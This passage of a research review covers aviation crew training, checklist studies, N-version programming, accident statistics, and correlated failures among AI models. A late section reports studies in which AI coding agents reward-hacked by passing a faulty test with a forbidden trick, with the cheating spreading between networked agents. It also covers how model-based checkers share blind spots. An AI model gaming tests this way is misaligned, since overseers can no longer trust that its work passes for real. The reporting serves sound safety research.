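Checklists and CRM can prevent accidents only by changing what pilots do, and accident records don't include the accidents a first officer prevented by speaking up in time. Researchers have therefore studied pilots directly, in simulators, in training and on ordinary flights.

### Simulator experiments

In *A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors*, Ruffell Smith (1979) had airline crews fly a complete simulated trip at two levels of workload, and recorded their actions, the state of the aircraft and their heart rates. Crews made more errors on average under the heavier workload, but the number varied widely from crew to crew. The increase in errors was associated with measures of vigilance and the number of days since a pilot's last flight, but not with the rise in heart rate. Crews also differed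 in how fast and in what order they made decisions, which seemed to depend on how well the captain managed the resources on the flight deck.

This last result was consistent with the new idea of training captains as managers, and it came out in the same year as NASA's CRM workshop. But the experiment varied the workload, not the captains' management skills. Captains who managed well may also have been better pilots in other ways, so the study could not show that teaching management would reduce errors.

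*A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (NTSB, 1994) reports that, in the same experiment, captains who were flying the aircraft took longer to decide to shut down a malfunctioning engine than captains who had left the flying to someone else. This supports the CRM advice to divide the work in an emergency.

Researchers were slower to test the design of checklists. In August 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed just after takeoff from Detroit because the crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the panels that give a wing extra lift at low speed. At the NTSB's hearing, the human factors researcher Earl Wiener testified that he knew of no research on how a checklist should be designed. Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, then searched American and Western European databases and found almost no research on the kinds of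 checklists in use at the time.

Most airlines at the time used a paper card, which couldn't mark the next item or keep track of items the crew had skipped. Some military aircraft carried a paper scroll that the pilot wound past a marker line. Other devices had slides that covered each finished item, or a small light beside each item that the pilot switched off.

Degani and Wiener cited a handbook on human error in nuclear power plants to show how much it helps to tick off checklist items. In the handbook's estimates, operators miss 10 items in 1,000 when a checklist has no way to tick them off, and three in 1,000 when it has one. On a ten-item list, the chance of missing at least one item would be about 10 percent without ticking and 3 percent with it. These estimates come from another industry, not from a trial in which airline crews used both paper and electronic lists. They also cover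 only missed items, so they leave out cases where a pilot ticks an item without looking at it.

### What CRM training changes

Researchers usually judge training at four levels, following D. L. Kirkpatrick's 1976 framework. *Reactions* are whether trainees liked the course, and *learning* is their knowledge and attitudes afterwards. *Behaviour* is whether they act differently, and *organisational impact* is whether the organisation gets the result it wanted, which for an airline means fewer accidents. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. For example, a first officer can enjoy a course on assertiveness, pass a test on it, and still keep quiet when a captain descends too low.

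*Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) pooled 16 evaluations of CRM courses. Trainees rated the courses 4 out of 5 on average. The training had large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. By convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.8 means the average trained person does better than about 79 percent of untrained people.

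An earlier review, *Does crew resource management training work?* (Salas and colleagues, 2006), was less encouraging. It examined 28 published accounts of CRM training in aviation, medicine, shipping, offshore oil and nuclear power. Trainees mostly liked the courses, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed, both between and within industries. As in their 2001 review, Salas and colleagues could not tell whether CRM had made any organisation safer.

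The two reviews may differ partly because they could include different studies. O'Connor and colleagues could pool only studies that reported enough data to calculate an effect. If studies with disappointing results left out this data more often, the pooled effects would be too high.

It is also unclear how long the effects last. The NTSB quotes FAA guidance, based on NASA and FAA research, that attitudes tend to return to their former levels without refresher training. Behaviour is hard to score, too. The General Accounting Office, which audited government programmes for Congress, examined CRM courses in its report *Human Factors* (1997). The FAA told it that science had not yet developed valid and reliable criteria for measuring CRM performance.

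### Why accidents are too rare to settle it

Helmreich and colleagues object that accidents are too rare for the fourth level to be measured by comparing the accident rates of trained and untrained crews, and rough figures support them. The NTSB cited crew errors in 29 fatal accidents involving large US airlines between 1978 and 1990, or about 2.2 a year. If a regulator had trained a random half of the industry, and the training had halved the rate of these accidents, the industry as a whole would still have had about 1.7 a year.

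A trial would need about 68 accidents to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. That would take about 40 years, during which half the country's pilots would have to go without the training. If the training cut the accident rate by only a quarter, the trial would take nearly 200 years.

Comparing individual airlines is even less practical. The GAO looked at 169 accidents at the ten largest US airlines from 1983 to 1995 and found CRM failures in about 15 of them. That averages about 1.5 per airline over 13 years, so a single accident could make a good training programme look bad.

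The training also differed between airlines. Some taught CRM in a classroom and flying skills separately in a simulator, while others combined the two. Under the FAA's traditional rules, inspectors had no common standard for judging the courses. One inspector told the GAO that he had approved a course partly because the airline had a good safety record and "would probably establish a good program".

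### Crews on ordinary flights

Observers can collect evidence much faster by recording errors than by waiting for crashes. Degani and Wiener rode in the cockpit on 72 flights with 42 crews at one US airline, without telling the crews what they were studying. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines.

Some crews ran the checklist from memory. At night, pilots took out the card but did not turn on a light to read it. Others touched the card without removing it from its slot. To save time, some called out several items at once and got back a string of answers. Pilots also answered a challenge as soon as they heard it, without looking at the switch or gauge, especially during the busy approach to landing.

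These shortcuts remove the redundancy that the checklist is supposed to provide, which is a second look at each control after a pilot has set it. If the pilot who answers relies on memory and the one reading aloud never looks up from the card, nobody has made a second check. The same distraction or habit then causes both the crew's memory and its checklist to fail.

Pilots told Degani and Wiener that they had sometimes looked at a control in the wrong position and perceived it as correctly set, because it had been on every earlier flight. Both pilots can have the same expectation. In one voluntary report to NASA, a crew worked out that on a hot day their heavy aircraft needed a different flap setting from usual. Both pilots then prepared for the usual setting and confirmed it on the checklist. One of them noticed the mistake halfway down the runway and moved the flaps in time.

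Interruptions caused other mistakes. In 1983 both engines of a Republic Airlines DC-9 stopped at 35,000 feet over Utah because the wing tanks had run dry, although the centre tank held plenty of fuel. During takeoff, a knob had come off the autopilot controls and distracted the pilots, and the captain had then called for the climb checklist at an unusual moment. The first officer paused partway through it to retract the flaps and change radio frequency, and later thought he had probably left the centre tank's pumps off. The crew restarted the engines at about 12,000 feet and landed at Las Vegas.

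Degani and Wiener described these habits on flights at a single airline but did not count them. Dismukes and Berman (2010) did so in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*. Berman watched 60 flights at three airlines, two American and one foreign, and tried to record every departure from written procedure, however small. He recorded 899, about 15 per flight, and 194 of them involved checklists. In the most common kind of checklist deviation, crews used the list to set the controls instead of setting them from memory and then checking them against the list, so there was no separate check.

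The number is high partly because crews had many chances to deviate. One airline's ten checklists contained 197 items, and a pilot could depart from procedure on each item in several ways. Dismukes and Berman put the error rate at probably well under 1 percent per opportunity, which is normal for skilled work. About half the flights had no more than two checklist deviations, while the rest had between three and 13.

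Crews did much worse at catching each other's deviations. They corrected or discussed only 18 percent, which left about 12 per flight that nobody mentioned. They caught 35 percent of mistakes in flying and setting up the aircraft, 14 percent of checklist deviations and 6 percent of lapses in monitoring. Captains who were monitoring caught 28 percent of the other pilot's deviations, while first officers in that role caught only 12 percent.

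That gap matters because CRM exists largely to get junior pilots to speak up, and the rules had required CRM training for US airline pilots since 1998. But without an untrained group for comparison, we can't tell how much worse the crews would have been without the training. First officers may also have had good reason to let trivial matters pass, since constant correction can make a cockpit tense. Dismukes and Berman examined the consequences of deviations on 31 of the flights and found that 89 percent had no effect beyond slightly weakening a safeguard. Another 9 percent put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as the wrong speed or height.

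Crews seem to do much better in simulators. Dismukes and Berman compare their 18 percent with the 63 percent of errors that crews detected and managed in an earlier simulator study. The studies counted different things, and Berman recorded very minor deviations. But a simulator cannot reproduce all the pressures of a real flight, so simulator evaluations in training may overstate how well crews perform at work.

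### The errors that end in accidents

Most of the lapses Berman saw were harmless, so we need accident records to find out which ones can kill. The NTSB reviewed 37 major accidents from 1978 to 1990 that it had blamed at least partly on the crew. It identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures by one crew member to notice or challenge another's error. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents.

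That proportion proves little by itself, because Berman counted more than six monitoring lapses per flight on 60 flights that did not crash. But the unchallenged errors in the NTSB's cases were far more serious than a missed callout. The NTSB had already named 90 percent of them as causes of the accidents or contributors to them. The largest group, 40 percent, were poor tactical decisions, usually a captain's failure to change plans when the situation demanded it. On ten of the flights, for example, the captain should have abandoned the landing and did not.

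A first officer may find it difficult to challenge a captain's decision to continue a landing, because the decision is a matter of judgement and there may be no clear moment to object. A switch in the wrong position is easier to point out because its position can be checked. The records did not show whether the first officers had missed the problem or had seen it and kept quiet. CRM training addresses silence more directly than poor attention, so it is hard to say how many of the accidents better training could have prevented.

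Comparing accidents with ordinary flights helps to sort the likely risk factors from the coincidences:

- *Captain flying.* The captain was at the controls in more than 80 percent of the accidents, but captains fly only about half of all flights. Among the 15 accidents that the NTSB thought least likely to be biased on this point, the figure was 13. That would happen by chance only about once in 270 times, although the NTSB itself drew no conclusion from it.
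- *New crews.* Of the 15 accidents with the relevant information, 11 happened on the pilots' first day together. Berman also saw substantially more deviations from crews on their first day or first flight together, which makes coincidence less likely.
- *Delays.* Of 31 accident flights, 17 had left late or were behind schedule. Berman did not find more deviations on late flights, so this figure may simply reflect how often flights run late.

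Checklists sometimes failed to catch the errors they were meant to catch. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, counted 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and did not catch the mistake with the checklist. A Delta Boeing 727 that crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth in August 1988 did not have its flaps extended, and neither did the Northwest aircraft that crashed a year earlier. Degani and Wiener report that the Delta crew had read out the flaps item and given the correct reply.

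In both crashes, the alarm that should have warned of the wrong setting also failed. A wrong setting and a failed alarm occurred together again in the Madrid crash of August 2008. An alarm is a more independent backup than a checklist because it does not rely on the pilots' attention, but the crew may not know that it has stopped working.

A working alarm helps only if the pilots understand it. In *Designing a Better Error Trap* (2010), an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, Berman and Dismukes describe how pilots can mistake a cabin pressure warning for the takeoff alarm, because the same horn sounds for both. If they do not realise the cabin has lost pressure, lack of oxygen disables both pilots, so neither can rescue the other. Something very similar happened on a Helios Airways Boeing 737 in August 2005. The autopilot kept the aircraft on its programmed route until it ran out of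 fuel over Greece.

After its review, the NTSB urged the FAA to require comprehensive CRM training. This was reasonable given how many errors had gone unchallenged. The accidents showed that crews needed better teamwork, but they did not show that a course could provide it.

### Accidents before and after the CRM policies

Rudari, Spence and colleagues, in *The Transformation of CRM-based Training and it Effects on Aviation Safety*, tried to measure the effect of CRM training on accidents directly. They searched the NTSB's database for accidents and incidents from 1960 to 2013 whose stated causes contained words linked to CRM, such as words for its core skills. They divided each year's count by the number of commercial departures and tested whether the trend changed between three periods: before 1990, 1990 to 1998, and 1999 on.

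The rate rose for decades, peaked at 10.11 per million departures in 1997, and later fell. Rudari and colleagues concluded that CRM policy had a significant effect. They suggested that airlines first complied on paper and only later put the training into practice, which would explain why the rate kept rising after the first policy.

A delayed effect is possible, but assuming one makes the theory hard to disprove, because a fall straight after 1990 would have counted as success and the actual rise counts as delayed success. The study had no comparison group, such as accidents with purely mechanical causes, to show what would have happened without CRM. Many other things changed in the same years, including aircraft, regulations and the joint safety work of industry and government. Rudari and colleagues also accepted results at a significance level of 10 percent, which allows twice as many false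 positives as the usual 5 percent.

The dates are also a problem, because no single year separates untrained crews from trained ones. United began its course in 1981. Rudari and colleagues treat the FAA's 1989 guidance as compulsory for scheduled airlines, but the NTSB described it as non-regulatory and was still asking for a requirement in 1994. The GAO gives March 1998 as the deadline for training pilots. The 1998 date makes the timing look better for CRM, since the rate peaked a year earlier, but it also coincides with the other improvements of the late 1990s.

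The long rise before 1997 is the strongest reason to doubt the measure. According to figures the NTSB cites, passenger deaths per million boardings fell from 0.42 in 1970–78 to 0.18 in 1986–88, while the rate of "CRM accidents" was climbing. Investigators may have written more about communication and teamwork as CRM made these ideas familiar. The keyword search would then find more CRM failures even if crews were working together better.

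### The same training in hospitals

Hospitals borrowed CRM from aviation to improve teamwork in settings such as emergency care and surgery. They are a useful place to test whether CRM works, because patients suffer complications far more often than airliners crash. If training cut a complication rate from 10 to 8 percent (invented figures), a study would need about 6,400 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, and somewhat more because hospitals train whole teams at a time. A group of large hospitals could treat that many patients within months.

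*A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) pooled 20 studies of teams in acute care. The table compares its results with those of the 2008 analysis.

| Outcome | O'Connor and colleagues (16 studies) | O'Dea and colleagues (20 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | 4 out of 5 | 4.25 out of 5 |
| Attitudes | large effect | small effect (0.22) |
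| Knowledge | medium effect | large effect (1.05) |
| Behaviour | large effect | large effect (1.25) |
| Safety or patient outcomes | not analysed | insufficient evidence |

Both analyses show a large effect on behaviour, so this is the best supported result. An effect of 1.25 would put the average trained person ahead of about 89 percent of untrained people. The small change in attitudes suggests that staff can learn to brief colleagues and speak up without first changing their minds about teamwork.

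Yet even in medicine, the studies did not establish that patients did better or that the benefits lasted. Rarity cannot fully explain this. O'Dea and colleagues called for stronger study designs, more precise outcome measures, and longer trials across several hospitals.

CRM training improves how crews work together, at least for a while. It has probably also prevented some airline accidents, since unchallenged errors have often led to them. But no study has measured how much of the fall in accidents is due to CRM or to checklists.

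## Tests of whether separately built systems fail independently

When organisations share a practice, one flaw can reach all of them. Working separately could protect them, but only if they don't make the same mistakes anyway. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on computer programs, because they can run a program a million times and count its failures.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

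In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program for the same task. The system runs all the programs at once and accepts the majority answer, as von Neumann proposed for vacuum tubes. Engineers generally accept that hardware failures from wear are independent. But in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a team led by NASA's David Eckhardt pointed out that mistakes in a program's design are not automatically independent.

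Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar data, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared their answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

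Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99 percent of the time. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, so a common teacher could not explain them.

Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of the problem were harder than others, and the students named surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult. One condition, for example, required a program to tell whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at any one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the cases.

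Differences in difficulty are enough to produce joint failures, even if no programmer influences another. Let θ be the probability that a newly written program fails on a particular input, and let p be the average of θ over all inputs. The probability that two separately written programs both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals:

P(both fail) = p² + variance of θ

Assuming independence gives only the p² term, which is correct if every input is equally hard, because the variance is then zero. As a hypothetical example, suppose instead that 1 percent of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on a tenth of those and never on other inputs. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If failures were independent, both programs would fail together on one input in a million, but the true rate is one in 10,000.

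### The dispute over the result

The main critic was Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped propose N-version programming. He and several former students blamed the result on a casual programming process, a small problem and too little testing. In their own experiment, they removed 82 faults from six programs before accepting them, and found only one pair of identical faults.

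In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that the critics had counted the wrong thing, because voting depends on whether programs fail on the same input, and quite different faults can cause that. The critics had not published failure rates or tested for independence. Their 64-page specification also dictated many of the algorithms, which left their six programs little room to differ. Eckhardt's team, which included one of the critics, had tested 20 programs written with methods close to UCLA's and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

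The critics were right that 27 short student programs cannot represent all software, and the factor of ten should not be applied elsewhere. Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the program they studied. They doubted that professionals' programs would fail more independently, because students' errors may well be more random. The most experienced real-time programmer in the experiment made several mistakes that others also made.

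They did not conclude that separate programs are useless either. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while groups of three that voted failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on only about one.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision. They used three programming languages and 23 models from several companies. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

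| Per million inputs | Students' programs | AI agents' programs |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Average failures, one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures, three voting | about 40 | 131 |

The excess of joint failures was smaller for the agents' programs than for the students', yet voting helped the agents' programs less. In both experiments, one bad program caused just over half of all the failures, and the other two programs in a group can easily outvote it. Without that program, the average number of failures per program falls to 358 and 173. Voting still improves greatly on the students' average but only modestly on the agents'.

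The reason is that many of the agents' programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Of the 210 pairs among the 21 programs that ever failed, 121 had identical sets of failures, often when the two programs came from different companies' agents and were written in different languages. When two such programs are in a group of three, they outvote the third even when it is right. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

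Using different models makes failures somewhat more independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models, most of them small or old, write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. That share fell to 24 percent when all five programs came from one model. Asking a model for unconventional solutions made almost no difference.

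### Dissimilar computers in airliners

Aircraft makers used separately written programs without waiting for the dispute to end. On the Airbus A310, two such programs, running on different microprocessors, control the wing's slats and flaps. The system continuously compares their outputs and disconnects if they differ by more than a set amount for too long. The crew can then fly on and land using backup procedures. Knight and Leveson's critics cited the later Airbus A320 as another example of the technique.

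When two programs give different results, a vote cannot settle which is right, so the A310's arrangement works only where the system can be safely switched off. It protects against a flaw in one microprocessor or a mistake by one programmer, but much less against problems arising from anything the two programs have in common.

Above all, the two programs have the same requirements, because they must do the same job. If the requirements specify a dangerous action in a situation that nobody foresaw, two programs that implement them correctly will both take it, and comparing their outputs will not reveal the error. Programs that receive the same inputs will also act on the same false reading.

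Two teams can write separate specifications and check them against each other, as one research group did before writing any code. Both teams still start from someone's idea of what the system should do. In another experiment, one person wrote all three specifications in different languages, so only their wording was independent, as Knight and Leveson noted.

Comparing the programs' intermediate results also makes the programs more alike, because engineers must have every program calculate the same quantities in much the same order. The UCLA group decided against using different algorithms for flight-control computers because they might cause timing problems and it would be hard to prove that their results would match. Knight and Leveson concluded that the differences between supposedly diverse programs in real systems are often minor.

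Nobody can measure how much independence remains at the level of reliability airliners need. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level. The tests would take far too long, as they would for any system that must run for a billion hours between failures. Dissimilar computers may make an airliner safer, but a manufacturer therefore cannot calculate how much safer by multiplying their failure rates.

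### Wrong answers that AI models share

Competing companies train their AI models separately, but they use similar methods and much of the same text from the internet. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, they agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and usually ten answers per question, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

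Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, the errors they still make overlap more, which is a reason to doubt that better models will be better backups for each other.

However, models can agree more often than random choice predicts because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and some questions are harder for all models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the same leaderboards with a baseline that allowed for difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

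Jo and colleagues had to estimate a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the method treats the questions in that blind spot as hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models hardly seemed correlated, and the correlation appeared only once they added other companies' models for comparison. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

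The right baseline depends on the purpose. It should allow for how hard the questions are if the aim is to find out whether the companies have copied each other, but not if someone is relying on one model to catch another's mistakes. That person is unprotected whenever both models get the same question wrong, whatever the reason.

A poor baseline can also make a result look much stronger than it is. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The errors of each pair of models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. Spiro contrasted this with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and called the models "a single oracle with noise".

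However, each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Both models' errors contain the same outcome, so they are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. If half the events happened and two machines each picked a random number between 0 and 1 for each event, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. The correlation expected by chance is therefore well above zero, and the human figures are a fair comparison only if researchers calculated them the same way. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

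Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline and asked which pairs of models share the fewest failures. They gave 38 models open-ended prompts and measured how similar the patterns in two models' answers were by how well a program could compress the answers together, after allowing for how often each character appeared. They then counted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks and subtracted the number expected by chance, based partly on how often other models chose each wrong answer. On the resulting scale, 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

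Shared failure was 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 among the least similar. Comparing the meaning of the answers did not help, with corresponding figures of 0.141 and 0.139. A developer could use such a test to choose a backup model, but Tieman and Markou only observed existing pairs and did not show that choosing this way makes a system safer. Even the least similar pairs failed together more often than expected by chance.

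### Common cause and spread

In all these experiments the models worked separately, so their shared failures came from a common cause, such as a hard question or similar training. Systems that communicate can also fail together because one system's failure causes another's.

In one experiment in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote code over five rounds while four reviewers, each instructed to look for different problems, commented on it. This reduced security flaws by up to half overall. Yet some kinds of flaw became more common in code that the reviewers considered ready to use, and many of these were the same across different models. Using models from different companies as writer and reviewers did not solve the problem. The experiment compared results between rounds but did not estimate how many blind spots the models would share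 by chance, so it cannot show how far they were from failing independently.

In another experiment, Ganesh and colleagues had the models rate job applicants and instructed one model to favour certain groups for two rounds. The other models picked up the bias and kept it after the instruction ended. This is an example of spread, because the bias started in one model and reached the others through their discussion.

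Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, measured spread more directly. AI agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by using a trick their instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

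Neighbours can behave alike for other reasons, so the stronger evidence comes from experiments that changed only what an agent saw. When a shared record included one cheat marked as accepted, cheating rose from 9 to 86 percent for one model and from 17 to 58 percent for another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test instead. Mixing models might therefore slow the spread of cheating, but every agent in the networks ran the same model, so Vaid did not test this.

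The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Keeping systems apart stops failures from spreading between them, but it also stops warnings, and it does not remove a common cause that is already present in each system. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. The beta-factor model covers only common causes, so it would leave out both the spread and the benefit of the warnings.

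### From wrong answers to failed safeguards

Wrong answers to exam questions are an imperfect proxy for failures of safety measures. An attacker would look for inputs that get past every safeguard, but nobody wrote the leaderboards' questions to defeat every model at once. Unusual inputs also seem to produce more shared failures. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs' failures coincided more strongly on extreme cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary ones. Both points suggest that average benchmark results understate the correlation that matters for safety.

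However, these studies gave the models the same task, while a developer can combine safeguards that work in different ways. For example, one model might check a second model's output for signs of trouble, while a separate control limits which files the second model can open. If the first model failed to flag a message, the second would still be unable to open restricted files. None of these studies measured how often such safeguards fail together.

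The closest evidence concerns models that check other models, as the code reviewers did. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. A developer that adds a rival's model as a second checker should therefore expect some extra protection, but less than if the two failed independently. It is much harder to infer from these results how likely two companies' whole safety programmes are to fail together, because that also depends on their staff, security and commercial pressures.

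## Accident rates across decades, countries and audited airlines

More than half a century of airline accident records provide evidence of how often whole organisations fail, which experiments on programs and AI models can't measure. The records leave no doubt that flying has become safer, but the cause is much harder to establish because airlines adopted common rules, training and audits in the same decades in which they bought better aircraft.

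### Half a century of falling risk

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated the worldwide risk of death per boarding, counting deliberate attacks as well as accidents, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying Keeps Getting Safer*.

| Period | Death risk per boarding | Times safer than the period before |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 | – |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 |
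| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 |

Flying was about 39 times safer in the last period than in the first. The risk fell by about 7 percent a year, which halves it every decade.

The biggest improvement came between 1998–2007 and 2008–17, after airlines had installed better terrain warnings and many had gone through the IOSA audit. But the risk had been halving every decade before either existed, so the trend has no clear break that can be attributed to one reform. Barnett and Reig Torra did not set out to explain the gains, though Barnett suggests they came from a mixture of technology, training and the work of bodies such as the FAA and the NTSB.

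### The same standards in different countries

Nearly every country belongs to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets minimum safety standards. Their safety records still differ, which suggests that agreeing to common standards is not enough to make flying equally safe everywhere.

Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three tiers. The first includes the United States, the European Union, China, Japan and Australia, the second includes Brazil, India, South Africa and Turkey, and the third is the rest of the world. In 2018–22 the risk of death was about 1 in 80 million boardings in each of the first two tiers. In the third it was about 1 in 2.2 million, 36.5 times the risk in the first.

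Barnett (2019), in *Airline Safety*, gave risks for similar groups in 2008–17 of 1 in 33.2 million for the safest, 1 in 7.4 million for the middle group and 1 in 1.2 million for the least safe. The middle group had therefore become about eleven times safer and narrowed the gap with the safest, while the least safe group had become less than twice as safe. But the figures for the safer countries depend on very few crashes. One accident in China in 2022 caused 123 of the 153 deaths in the top two tiers.

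Barnett moved China and Eastern Europe into the safest group because of their good records, so he partly sorted the countries by their results. Sorting by results can create a gap where none exists, but it made little difference here. Before the move, the risk was 1 in 28.8 million in the safest group and 1 in 1.3 million in the most dangerous group.

Barnett also tested whether countries within a group differed from each other. Among the traditionally rich countries, the differences were smaller than chance alone would usually produce. We would expect this if strong regulators enforced similar rules, but these countries also share wealth, modern aircraft and good airports.

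ICAO audits how well each government oversees its airlines and gives it a percentage score, which its *Indicator Catalogue 1.001* calls "effective implementation". According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ICAO found that the scores correlated with accident rates. *International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) used a regression and found that deaths were associated with countries' compliance with ICAO standards, as well as with national income and population. A government that enforces aviation rules well probably does other things well, so even a regression that includes income can't isolate the effect of the rules.

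Countries share an obligation to investigate accidents, but they meet it unevenly. IATA found that governments had properly completed only 63 percent of the reports due on accidents from 2019 to 2023. The share was 19 percent in Africa, which also had the highest accident rate. But it was highest, at 81 percent, in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries whose accident rate is well above the world average. Completing the reports isn't enough to make a region safe, although each missing report may deprive other countries of a lesson.

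Even airlines under the same regulator can have very different safety records. Barnett and Higgins, in *Airline Safety: The Last Decade* (1989), compared established US airlines with jet airlines that started after the government deregulated the industry. From 1979 to 1986, the new airlines' average death risk per flight was twelve times that of the established airlines, although most of the new airlines had no fatal accidents.

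### What two crashes did to the 2025 figures

IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights. That is 1.32 per million, down from 1.42 in 2024 but above the average of 1.27 for the five years to 2025. Most accidents killed nobody, and the most common kind was a tail striking the runway. Yet fatality risk nearly tripled, from 0.06 to 0.17 per million flights.

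There were 38.7 million flights in 2025, so each crash that killed everyone aboard added about 0.026 per million flights to fatality risk, whatever the size of the aircraft. Two accidents together added about 0.05. In January, a PSA Airlines jet collided with a military helicopter in Washington, DC, killing all 64 people on the jet. In June, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed at Ahmedabad, killing 241 people on board.

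These two accidents caused 77 percent of the year's deaths on board but only about half of the rise in fatality risk. Without them, the risk would have been about 0.12, the same as the five-year average. The number of fatal accidents rose only from seven to eight, but far fewer people survived them. The eight accidents in 2025 were equivalent to losing everyone on 6.6 aircraft, compared with 2.3 in 2024. With so few accidents, the rise is almost no evidence about the long-term trend.

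Changes in definition can also outweigh real changes. IATA (2025) reported 46 accidents for 2024, a rate of 1.13. A year later, IATA revised its definition of an accident and its flight counts, and reported 54 accidents and a rate of 1.42 for the same year. IATA counts an accident without deaths if the damage exceeds $1 million or 10 percent of the aircraft's reserve value, whichever is lower. It has not adjusted the $1 million for inflation since 2005, so its figures now include milder accidents and understate the improvement.

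### Do audits make airlines safer?

In 2025 airlines on the IOSA registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights and other airlines had 2.55, a ratio of 2.6. The audited airlines had 30 accidents and the others had 21. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is √(1/30 + 1/21), or 0.28, which gives a rough 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 4.5 for the ratio.

The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, especially since it appears year after year. The ratio was also 2.6 over the five years to 2025. FlightGlobal reported rates of 1.48 and 4.99 for 2010–14, a ratio of 3.4, and IATA (2023) gave ratios of 4 for 2022 and 2.5 for the period since 2005. IATA (2026) states in a fact sheet that the audit "is demonstrated to improve safety performance".

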